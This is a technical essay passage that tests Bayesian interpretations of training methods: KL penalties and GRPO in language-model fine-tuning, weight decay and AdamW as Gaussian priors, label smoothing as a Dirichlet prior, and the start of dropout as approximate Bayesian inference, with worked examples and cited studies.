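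*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a broad family of divergences. No single divergence was best for every target, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, often balanced reward and variety well.

Kruszewski and colleagues applied the idea to mathematical proofs. Their target is the base model conditioned on the proof being correct, which they approximate using divergences with an adjustable setting. Changing the setting trades precision (how often a single attempt succeeds) against coverage (how many problems are solved across many attempts). On a set of theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, their method had the best coverage of those they compared.

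Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the penalty to use divergences that punish a model for dropping answers. They report better results whether the model gets one attempt or many. In Fan's experiments, imitating reward-weighted answers worked about as well as standard methods on the same budget.

Other researchers have chosen targets with no Bayesian form. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads a model to produce outcomes with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Outcomes with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 then have probabilities of 0, one third and two thirds, whatever probabilities the base model gave them.

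### GRPO has a different optimum

Fidelity requires that developers use an algorithm that aims at π*. Many of them use GRPO, which scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same prompt. Vojnovic and Yun worked out its *stationary policies*, the models that further training would leave unchanged. (They ignored clipping, a safeguard that limits the size of each update.) With large groups, a stationary policy satisfies

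π(y) = π0(y) / [1 − (r(y) − m)/(βs)]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. This isn't an exponential, and it gives noticeably different answers. In the three-answer example with β = 1:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Target distribution π* | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| GRPO's stationary policy | 0.285 | 0.152 | 0.563 |

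The target makes B more probable than it was under the base model, while GRPO makes it less probable. B's reward of 1 is above the base model's average of 0.4, but GRPO compares it with the trained model's average of 1.28. As with the reversed penalty, the factor by which GRPO multiplies an answer's base probability also depends on the other answers, so it can't be a likelihood.

The difference is greatest when the base model rarely succeeds. For pass/fail rewards and large groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's stationary policy passes with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). With β = 0.04, this bound is 99.8%, even if the base model passes only one time in a trillion, while the exponential target would pass 7% of the time. In practice, GRPO learns only from answers it samples, so it would almost certainly not find such a rare success. But the base model's probabilities have little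 effect on GRPO's optimum at this β.

The developer could restore the exponential target by no longer dividing rewards by their standard deviation and by weighting each penalty term by the ratio of its answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. Without this weighting, the penalty would still be the reversed one.

### How the penalty enters the program

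The reversal comes from a programming detail. KL(π, π0) is an average over answers that π writes, so changing π changes both the log ratio of π(y) to π0(y) for each answer and how often the model writes that answer. A program that adds an estimate of the divergence to the *loss*, the quantity it minimises, usually treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it accounts only for the change in the log ratio. A program that subtracts the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in how often each answer is written.

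In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems to compare both placements for two common estimates. The first is the plain log ratio, log[π(y)/π0(y)]. The second is π0(y)/π(y) − 1 − log[π0(y)/π(y)], which has the same average but usually varies less from sample to sample.

| Estimate | Placement | Effect on the average update | Training |
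| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain log ratio | Reward | Correct for KL(π, π0) | Stable |
| Plain log ratio | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| Second estimate | Reward | Incorrect | Collapsed partly or completely |
| Second estimate | Loss, as in GRPO | Reversed divergence for each token | Stable |

The apparent penalty in the second row's program has no effect on average and only adds noise. The probabilities of all answers always add up to one, so when the model changes, the average change in log π(y) is zero.

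The correct version also produced better models than GRPO's version. With β = 0.05, one model's scores were 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on tests in physics, chemistry and biology, which it hadn't trained on. For the other model the gains were 16% and 4%. (These are relative improvements.)

This is a good reason to implement the intended penalty correctly. It's weaker evidence for the Bayesian reading, because both stable versions scored better with a smaller β. GRPO's version also trained reliably while following a different penalty, so we can't attribute the success of models trained with it to their closeness to π*.

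### Training without a penalty

Under the Bayesian reading, developers who leave out the penalty, as GLM-5's did, also discard the prior. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the base model and the model in training wouldn't both fit in the memory of its two processors. That is a sensible engineering decision, but a lack of memory would be an odd reason to discard a prior.

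Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how much the penalty helps when a reward model makes mistakes. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they trained a language model against a small reward model, its gold score rose and then fell. At a given distance from the base model, the penalty improved the language model's score from the small reward model but not its gold score. They compared the penalty's effect to *early stopping* (ending the training sooner) and cautioned that the result might depend on their settings.

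A calculation suggests why stopping early could do the same job. Suppose training changes each answer's probability in proportion to that probability and to how far the answer's reward exceeds the current average:

rate of change of π(y) = π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

The log ratio of two answers then changes at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards. After training for a time t, the model is

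π(y) = π0(y) × exp(t × r(y)) / Z

This is the target distribution with β = 1/t, although the objective contains no penalty. Stopping at t = 2 gives the target for β = 0.5. Real training only roughly resembles this, because a network can't adjust each answer separately. But if the approximation is at all good, a developer can reach π* without the penalty. If training continues indefinitely, though, it drives the model towards the highest-reward answers, which is why *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward and says that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure.

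Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a related explanation of why models trained without a penalty often remain close to the base model. They found that reinforcement learning damaged a model's older abilities less than training on example answers did, when both methods reached similar performance on a new task. The damage tracked the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning makes the successful answers among those the model already gives more frequent, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point. Example answers can come from anywhere and may pull the model much further away. In a small test case, training on examples chosen to minimize the divergence did even less damage than reinforcement learning, which suggests that closeness itself protects the older abilities.

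This supports the practical case for staying near the base model but weakens the case for the penalty, since training may keep the model close even without the penalty.

The penalty still helps in some settings. Shah and colleagues found that it stabilised training when the model learned from answers that older versions of it had written. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO got worse during training when success was rare and the penalty was absent. That experiment had no base model, though. The penalty held the model close to a recent copy of itself, so it could only limit sudden changes.

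### Pass/fail rewards as conditioning

A defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that these recipes often use pass/fail rewards. With such rewards, the target approaches ordinary conditioning as β shrinks, so dropping the penalty would be the natural end point.

Dymetman proves that of all the distributions whose outputs always pass, the conditioned model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, so it scores highest among them under even a tiny KL penalty. But the defender's conclusion doesn't hold when the penalty weight β is exactly zero. The table gives the score J for four models when outputs A and B pass and C fails.

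| Model | β = 0 | β = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model conditioned on passing (A 78%, B 22%) | 1 | 0.99989 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.99964 |
| Always B | 1 | 0.99839 |
| A and B in the base model's ratio, but C once in 1,000 answers | 0.999 | 0.99890 |

With no penalty, every distribution over the passing answers scores 1, so the objective doesn't favor the conditioned model. With β = 0.001, the conditioned model scores highest, but it beats "always A" by only 0.00025. One extra failure in a batch of 1,000 answers changes the average reward by four times that margin. A varied model that fails once in 1,000 answers also scores lower than one that always gives A, so a network that can't vary its answers without failing that often will score higher by giving up the variety.

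The tied model that training reaches depends on the algorithm. Under the idealised rule above, A and B have equal rewards, so their ratio never changes and training ends at the conditioned model. Ordinary gradient ascent changes the ratio, even in the simple case where each answer has its own adjustable score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. It raises the score of each passing answer in proportion to the answer's current probability. A starts out more probable than B, so its score rises faster, its lead grows, and the model eventually gives only A.

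A trained model can stay close to the base model, as Pari and colleagues found, and still lose many of its ways of solving a problem. A model that always answers A has a KL divergence of 0.36 from the base model, compared with 0.11 for the conditioned model. More generally, dropping half of the correct answers, by probability, from a model that already passes every time adds only 0.69 nats of KL divergence.

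A small positive β doesn't reliably prevent this either. When Dymetman repeated the three-symbol experiment with a model that could represent the conditioned distribution exactly, gradient ascent still collapsed for small β.

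## Weight decay and label smoothing read as priors

Weight decay and label smoothing are two standard techniques for training a network on labelled examples. The network assigns a probability to every possible label, so the data have an ordinary likelihood and nobody needs to invent an event. The Bayesian reading of these techniques has a doubtful prior, unlike that of fine-tuning, where the prior is believable and the likelihood is doubtful.

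### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

*Weight decay* is the penalty on squared weights from the example with two thermometers. With it, the objective is

average loss + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, λ is a coefficient, and the loss on one example is minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the simplest training algorithm, repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and moves each weight against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient of the penalty is λw. With a step size, or *learning rate*, of η, the penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, which is why it is called weight decay.

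Now suppose someone believes, before seeing any data, that each weight independently follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². The log prior is a constant minus ‖w‖²/(2s²), and the log-likelihood of N examples is −N times the average loss. Adding the two, changing the sign and dividing by N gives, apart from a constant,

average loss + ‖w‖² / (2Ns²)

So the MAP estimate is the network that minimises the weight-decay objective with

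λ = 1 / (N × s²)

In the thermometer example, with a prior variance of 1, the weights 501 and −499 have a lower prior density than the weights 1 and 1 by a factor of e^250,000. This restates the practical argument for the penalty as a belief.

The N in the formula is new, however. Bayes' rule counts the likelihood once for every example but the prior only once, so the prior should matter less as data accumulate. If someone measures an unknown number N times, with an error variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the MAP estimate is N/(N + 1) times the average measurement. That is half the average after one measurement and 99.9% of it after a thousand. Likewise, a developer who collects ten times as much data should divide λ by ten. Keeping λ fixed amounts to cutting the prior variance to a tenth after finding out how much data there is.

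The Bayesian reading works well for simple linear models. Someone can estimate s² from earlier work with similar thermometers, and a computer can find the exact minimum, so the reading can pass the tests of both independence and fidelity.

The prior is much harder to believe for a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay coefficient. With a trillion tokens as the examples, the formula then gives a prior standard deviation of about three millionths, far smaller than typical weights in trained networks. Nobody seems to have chosen 0.1 by thinking about how large the weights should be.

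### AdamW doesn't aim at the MAP estimate

Developers usually train large networks with Adam or a variant of it, not with plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. If the squared penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same estimate. If the typical gradient is 0.1 for one weight and 10 for another, the penalty shrinks the first weight at 100 times the rate of the second.

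In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed AdamW, which leaves the squared penalty out of the loss and instead shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. They proved that no coefficient on the squared penalty makes an adaptive algorithm take the same steps.

If Adam's divisors never changed, AdamW would minimise a different penalty, in which each squared weight is multiplied by its own divisor. That penalty would correspond to a Gaussian prior with less variance for weights with large gradients. But the divisors depend on the data and change throughout training, so they can't come from a prior belief. AdamW's decay is therefore not the gradient of a log-prior added to the log-likelihood.

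Adam with the penalty in the loss aims at the MAP estimate, but Loshchilov and Hutter report that AdamW lowered test error on image classification by about 15% in relative terms. Developers then adopted AdamW, even though it fails the fidelity test.

In *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, Aitchison (2018) gives AdamW a Bayesian reading by treating training as inference about the best value of each weight, given the current values of the others. This best value drifts as the others change. Aitchison assumes that between batches it moves a little at random and shrinks slightly towards zero. The shrinkage applies equally to every weight, however uncertain its value, so it matches AdamW's weight decay rather than a penalty in the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter added the argument to their AdamW paper after Aitchison pointed it out to them.

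Aitchison built his theory to explain why Adam divides by the typical gradient, and the form of the decay came out of the same calculation. The match therefore has some use-novelty in Worrall's sense, which makes it better than one made after the fact. But someone still has to add the shrinkage, and Loshchilov and Hutter add it for an engineering reason, to stop the values growing without bound. It also looks suspicious that Bayesian accounts were available for both versions, since the ordinary Gaussian prior would have explained the result if Adam with the penalty in the loss had worked better.

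*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) moves further from a fixed prior by making the decay coefficient proportional to the learning rate, which usually falls during training. It reports steadier weights and gradients and, with one optimiser, better models.

### When the size of the weights doesn't matter

Many networks *normalise* the output of a layer. Batch normalisation subtracts the output's average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation, so outputs of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If we halve the layer's weights, the outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which normalise to the same values. The function the network computes therefore depends only on the direction of the layer's weights, not their overall size. This property is called *scale invariance*.

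This is awkward for the Gaussian prior. Halving the weights leaves the likelihood unchanged and raises the prior density, and halving them again raises it further. At zero the function is undefined, because the network would have to divide zero by zero. So the posterior density has no highest point, and there is no MAP estimate for weight decay to find. (Programs add a tiny constant to the divisor, so this is exactly true only without that constant.)

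The full posterior does exist, but for these layers its predictions don't depend on the prior's variance. A Gaussian prior with equal variances makes every direction equally probable, whatever the variance is, and the likelihood depends only on the direction. A strict Bayesian would therefore expect changing λ in a normalised layer to have no effect on the predictions.

Weight decay has a large effect on accuracy even in normalised layers, where the penalty doesn't restrict what the network can compute. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With SGD, weight decay raised accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then applied the decay either to the final layer alone, which had no normalisation, or to all the other layers, which did. Nearly all the benefit came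 from the normalised layers.

Their explanation is that weight decay changes the *effective learning rate*. In a scale-invariant layer, rescaling the weights doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights and each step along it makes them slightly longer. Doubling their length halves the gradient, and a step of a given length turns a vector twice as long only half as far, so the same learning rate changes the direction a quarter as much. In one run without decay, the effective learning rate fell tenfold within 50 passes through the data. With decay, it stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions. Larger steps are noisier because each batch is a random sample, and other research suggests that this noise helps a network do well on new examples.

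Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network without decay and, after every pass, rescaling the weights of each normalised layer to the length they had in a network trained with decay. The rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions at that moment, only the size of later steps. It removed almost all of the accuracy gap between training with and without decay, and adding decay to the final layer removed the rest. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least for networks of this kind.

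The effect of weight decay also depended on the optimiser. For a network without normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, weight decay raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points with SGD and by 4.0 points with one version of K-FAC, a more elaborate optimiser. The paper's other two mechanisms concern K-FAC. A prior is part of the objective, so it gives no reason to expect such differences unless the optimisers reach different points on the same objective.

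In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that algorithms do reach different solutions. They trained networks on photographs with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value for all of them. The runs finished with the same training loss and total squared weight, and so the same penalised objective. On the Bayesian reading these networks have equal posterior density, yet their test errors differed. The best results occurred where the product of the learning rate η and λ was roughly constant, which suggests that decay and learning rate act jointly.

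"Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?" reports an effect in language models that a prior can't explain. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for about one pass through a set of web text, barely overfit even without decay, but decay still lowered the *training* loss. If training reached the minimum, a penalty could only raise the average training loss or leave it unchanged. Decay can lower it only because training stops before then, so its benefit depends on how fast the network learns.

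They checked this by training without decay while adjusting the learning rate at each step to match the effective rate of a run with decay, and the whole loss curve matched. In bfloat16, a number format that stores only 7 binary digits of each fraction instead of the usual 23, the matched runs broke down partway through. In a separate test with longer texts and a higher learning rate, all three runs without decay broke down in bfloat16, while runs with decay stayed stable. Preventing rounding errors is a good reason to use weight decay, but it doesn't depend on any prior belief about the weights.

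Scale invariance may also explain AdamW's advantage. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) analyses how fast the weights change direction once their growth and shrinkage balance. This rate is similar across the network with AdamW but uneven when Adam minimizes a loss that includes the penalty, which the paper offers as a possible reason for the difference in performance.

### Does more data call for less decay?

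The Gaussian reading implies that λ should fall in proportion to N. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, tested nearly the same rule but derived it differently. If u is the step that Adam proposes before multiplying by the learning rate, AdamW's update is

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w + ηλ × (u/λ)

This is the formula for a moving average of u/λ that reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1, it reaches back 10,000 steps. (The picture is a little loose, because later updates depend on the weights that earlier ones produced.)

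Wang and Aitchison proposed that the best averaging time, measured in passes through the dataset, stays about the same as the dataset grows. Ten times as much data means ten times as many steps per pass, so λ should be a tenth as large. They trained image classifiers on between 80,000 and 1.28 million small pictures, and a language model on a quarter, a half and all of a web-text collection. As the data grew, the best λ fell steeply, while the best averaging time changed much less.

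The prior predicts this consequence correctly, but so does an account without a prior. We can test between them by varying the batch size, the number of examples processed at once. A prior is a belief about the weights held before training, so it shouldn't depend on that number. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models, most of them for one pass over the data. With model size and data fixed, the best λ rose in proportion to the batch size over a range of 63 to 2,016 sequences.

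| Change | Best λ if it expresses a fixed prior | Best λ if it sets an averaging time | What researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the data, several passes | A tenth | A tenth | Close to a tenth (Wang and Aitchison) |
| Ten times the data, one pass | A tenth | A tenth | About a third (Bergsma and colleagues) |
| Twice the batch size | No change | Twice | About twice (Bergsma and colleagues) |
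| Half the learning rate | No change | Twice | About twice (D'Angelo and colleagues, for SGD) |

The second row counts against both accounts. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best averaging time, as a share of the whole run, is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of tokens per weight. With model size, batch size and learning rate fixed, the best λ therefore falls to about a third when the data grows tenfold. The averaging account is consistent with this if longer runs need to average over a smaller share of their steps, but nobody derived that in advance.

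Wang and Aitchison found that wider networks need more weight decay when developers lower the learning rate in the usual way as width grows. A Bayesian could explain this result too. Developers commonly draw the initial weights at random with variance inversely proportional to width. If the prior has the same variance, the formula gives a λ proportional to width. But this explanation doesn't help with the third and fourth rows.

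Tuning λ has a modest practical benefit. In one set of runs by Bergsma and colleagues, tuning it instead of leaving it at 0.1 lowered the loss, which was about 2.6, by at most 0.016 at batch sizes up to 2,016. The largest reduction was 0.032, at a batch size of 8,064.

Weight decay matters more when developers run short of text and have to repeat it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best coefficient was 1.6 for a model with 300 million weights trained for 16 passes over its data, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion weights trained for 8 passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for the extra loss that repetition causes, and found that a coefficient of 1.0 reduced the overfitting term by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong decay also helps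 diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

This is the best evidence for the older view that weight decay prevents overfitting, and it fits a prior, which implies a larger λ when there is less data. It makes the claim in D'Angelo and colleagues' abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" look too strong, though their conclusion says "seldom". But the reduction in overfitting doesn't show that the Gaussian prior is the reason for it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* also found that strong decay slowed learning at first and then made loss fall rapidly near the end, so training dynamics matter too. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that batch size materially affects how well models learn from repeated text.

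The Gaussian reading of weight decay thus does well on consequence only for dataset size, and for modern networks it fails on independence and fidelity. An engineer choosing λ for a new language model would do better to start from the averaging time than from a belief about the weights.

### One penalty, several priors

Even where an algorithm finds the exact minimum, the penalty may not reveal the prior. Suppose someone measures x, gets y with normally distributed error, and estimates x by minimising

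½(y − x)² + φ(x)

where φ is a penalty. If the error variance is 1, this is the MAP estimate for a prior proportional to exp(−φ(x)), so people often read φ as minus the log of the prior. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, proved that this is only one possible reading. For *any* prior, the posterior mean is also the solution of a problem with this form, for some penalty, and that penalty is generally not minus the log of the prior.

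A small example shows how different the two readings can be. Suppose x is certainly either 1 or −1, with equal probability. After a measurement of y = 1, the posterior probability of x = 1 is 88%, so the posterior mean is 0.76. In general the mean is tanh(y), a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1. The penalty whose minimum is always at tanh(y) has the slope

φ′(x) = artanh(x) − x

for x between −1 and 1, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This slope is negative below zero and positive above it, so the penalty is smallest at x = 0. Someone who read it as a log-prior would conclude that 0 is the most plausible value of x. Under the prior that actually produced the estimate, 0 is impossible.

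The prior we recover depends on whether we treat the estimate as the posterior's mode or its mean. The exception is a Gaussian prior in a linear model with normal errors, where the mode and mean coincide. Weight decay in such a model therefore corresponds to the same prior either way. This doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their posteriors aren't Gaussian.

Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, extend the result to some other kinds of error, including counts that follow a variant of the Poisson distribution. So a squared-error term needn't mean that anyone assumed normal errors either. They object to a "reverse reading" of penalties, which infers a person's beliefs from their choice of objective. Their main example is the penalty on the sum of absolute values. It is the MAP penalty for a Laplace prior centred on zero, but people choose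 it because it sets many values exactly to zero. Signals drawn from a Laplace distribution usually aren't close to having many zeros. They cite a result that when a signal does follow this distribution, and measurements are few and accurate, the squared penalty reconstructs it better. The supposed prior is therefore a poor guide to when the absolute-value penalty works.

### Label smoothing as a Dirichlet prior

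A classifier trained in the usual way earns a lower loss whenever it gives the correct label more probability, so it keeps pushing that probability towards 1. Szegedy and colleagues proposed a softer target in 2016. If there are K classes and the smoothing parameter is α, *label smoothing* replaces the label with a distribution that gives

- 1 − α + α/K to the given label
- α/K to each other label

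With ten classes and smoothing weight α = 0.1, label smoothing uses a target that assigns probability 0.91 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the others. The loss is the average of −log p under this target, where p is the network's distribution over labels. It is lowest when p equals the target.

Label smoothing usually improves accuracy only slightly. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists earlier results in which it reduced an image classifier's error from 23.1% to 22.8% and raised a translation system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. In one speech-recognition system, the word error rate fell more, from 8.9% to 7.0%.

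Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, derive it from a prior. For a given input, let z be the unknown probabilities of the K labels. The *Dirichlet distribution* is a standard prior for such a list of probabilities. With the same parameter, 1 + b/K, for every class, its log density is

(b/K) × (log z₁ + … + log z_K) + constant

The likelihood of label y is z_y, so adding log z_y to the prior's log density gives the log posterior. For one observed label, this is a constant multiple of the label-smoothing objective if b = α/(1 − α). When α = 0.1, b is 1/9, so the prior has the weight of one ninth of an observation, spread evenly over the classes.

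The trouble starts when an input appears more than once. If a picture has received the same label n times, the Dirichlet posterior is highest where that label has probability

(n + b/K) / (n + b)

Label smoothing softens every copy of the label, which counts the prior n times.

| Times the input appears, always with the same label | Optimum with label smoothing | Optimum with the Dirichlet prior |
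| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

A person who is still only 91% sure after a thousand identical observations isn't updating on them. Keeping λ fixed while the dataset grows has the same fault.

Zhang and Sabuncu can reply that they give each training input its own prior, and that most photographs appear only once. But they acknowledge that the purpose of training a network is to let similar pictures inform each other. After thousands of clear pictures of frogs, the smoothed target for "frog" on the next one is still 0.91. And in language modelling, short passages do recur many times.

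Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, made the same objection to the fixed mixture. Their network instead outputs a Dirichlet distribution and learns to match the posterior, in which the prior acts as a fixed number of extra observations. They report consistent improvements, including for a large network on the standard ImageNet photo collection. To stabilize training, they multiplied the prior's term by a tuned coefficient, which they show is equivalent to searching for the prior's strength. Their method therefore counts the prior correctly but still sets its strength by tuning.

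The prior also depends on whether 0.91 is the posterior mode or the posterior mean, as in Gribonval's result. If it is the mode, the Dirichlet parameter must be 1.011 for every class, which makes almost all lists of probabilities about equally plausible. Someone with that prior who had seen one label would expect a second label for the same picture to match the first only 18% of the time. If it is the mean, the parameter must be 0.011, which expresses near-certainty that each picture has one dominant label, and the expected agreement rises to 91%.

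The mean version might pass the independence test, because it gives α a meaning that researchers could check by asking two people to label the same pictures. But if CIFAR-10's labels are as reliable as Adlam and colleagues suggest, people would agree well over 91% of the time, and α should be less than 0.1.

Zhang and Sabuncu used their reading to look for a better prior that differs between inputs. In *self-distillation*, a network learns from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, and they treat those predictions as the prior. They repeated this for ten generations on CIFAR-100, and accuracy generally rose. They also devised a method that needs less computation and often beat ordinary label smoothing. The reading was clearly a useful source of ideas, but the earlier network is an odd prior because it learned from the same labels that the update counts again.

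### Labels that are sometimes wrong

People sometimes justify label smoothing by saying that some labels are mistaken. That is a claim about the likelihood, and it leads to a different loss. Suppose that a fraction ε of labels are drawn at random from all K classes and the rest are right. If the network gives the true class distribution p, the probability of observing label y is

(1 − ε) × p_y + ε/K

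The loss is minus the logarithm of this sum. Label smoothing instead adds up one logarithm for each class. The table compares the losses for ten classes with α and ε both 0.1, when the network divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes.

| Probability given to the observed label | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Noisy-label likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.48 | 4.52 |
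| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

Label smoothing penalises a network for being 99.9% sure, even when it is right. Under the noisy-label likelihood, the network minimises its loss by becoming certain of the true class, because the likelihood already accounts for wrong labels. This loss also never exceeds about 4.6, which limits the influence of any one badly mislabelled image.

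The difference grows with more data. Suppose 1,000 people label the same picture of a frog, and 910 of them write "frog" while ten choose each of the other nine classes. These are the proportions that 10% noise should produce. The noisy-label likelihood is highest when the network gives "frog" a probability of 1. Training with the ordinary loss leads to a probability of 0.91, which reproduces the noise. Label smoothing leads to 0.83, because it adds noise to labels that are already noisy.

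Heinonen, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing*, point out that the smoothed loss, unlike a proper likelihood, isn't normalised over the labels. If we exponentiate the negative loss and sum over the ten labels, the total is 1 for a network that spreads its probability evenly and 0.70 for one that matches the smoothed target, with 0.91 on one label. The loss therefore fails McAlinn and Takanashi's check as a likelihood and needs the prior to complete it.

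They also propose a way of using smoothing that has a better independent justification. During training they blur pictures or add noise to them, and they smooth the labels more when the damage is greater, reasoning that a badly damaged picture is weaker evidence of its class. They report better accuracy and better estimates of uncertainty on corrupted pictures. The amount of smoothing follows a stated rule based on the information left in the picture, though they tuned how steeply the smoothing increases.

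### What smoothing does to a network

The clearest benefit is to *calibration*, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Müller and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They also tried *temperature scaling*, which leaves training unchanged and divides the network's scores by a single number afterwards.

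| Task | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Both methods work well, and temperature scaling needs no prior. The improvement is only weak evidence for the Dirichlet reading, because any method that reduces confidence will help an overconfident network. The target of 0.91 should make a network that is right 99% of the time underconfident.

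In translation, label smoothing raised the BLEU score but lowered the probability the model gave to the correct words. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that label smoothing improves the model's estimates of those probabilities.

Müller and colleagues also examined the networks' last layer before the output. Without smoothing, pictures of one class form a broad cluster there, and a picture's position shows which other classes it resembles. With smoothing, the clusters are tight and equally far apart. The smoothed target for a toy poodle gives "miniature poodle" the same probability as "tench", a fish, so the network learns to discard the resemblance between the two poodles.

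This causes trouble when a second network learns from the first one's predictions. In a test on handwritten digits, a teacher network trained with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing did better, at 0.59%, but its student did worse, at 0.91%. An even prior over the classes could explain why a network starts out treating all wrong answers alike, but not why it should still do so after training on thousands of poodle images, since evidence about resemblances would outweigh a prior worth a ninth of an observation.

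Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, applied label smoothing to language models, which tend to become overconfident when trained to follow instructions. Smoothing reduced this overconfidence in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with almost no effect on accuracy in a broad test of knowledge. The benefit was clear for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights but much smaller for versions with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute the smaller benefit to the combination of a small network and a large vocabulary, which limits how confident the model can become.

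The proof that label smoothing is MAP estimation assumes that the prior over the next token is the same for every text. This is very implausible for language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the target gives one millionth to each wrong token, whether it is a near-synonym of the correct one or a fragment of computer code. A model that matched these targets exactly would write a random token about one time in ten.

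## Dropout read as approximate Bayesian inference

Dropout in effect trains a huge number of related networks at once, whereas weight decay and label smoothing each train only one. It therefore has a more ambitious Bayesian reading, as an approximation to a whole posterior. If that reading is right, engineers who use dropout can also find out how uncertain each prediction is.

At each training step, dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units (the small calculations that make up its layers), often half of them, along with their connections. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, presented it as a way to reduce overfitting with little computation and gave two practical reasons why it works. First, it stops units from *co-adapting*, or depending too closely on particular other units, because any of those may be missing at the next step. Second, it resembles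 averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks, which reduces overfitting but is slow when the networks are large. If dropout can switch off 20 of a network's units, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible *thinned* networks that can remain, and each step trains one of them. To make predictions, engineers normally switch every unit on and scale the weights down to compensate, which roughly averages the thinned networks.

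### From random masks to a posterior

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that engineers who train with dropout are already doing approximate Bayesian inference. Their main derivation concerns deep Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions. A second paper, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015), gives a simpler version for Bayesian neural networks:

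1. Let M be the network's adjustable weights. Draw a *mask*, a random list with a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to switch off, and set the weights that carry a switched-off unit's output to zero. M and the random masks together define a probability distribution q over networks.
2. Use q as the approximation in variational inference. Training should then maximise the average log-likelihood under q minus KL(q, prior).
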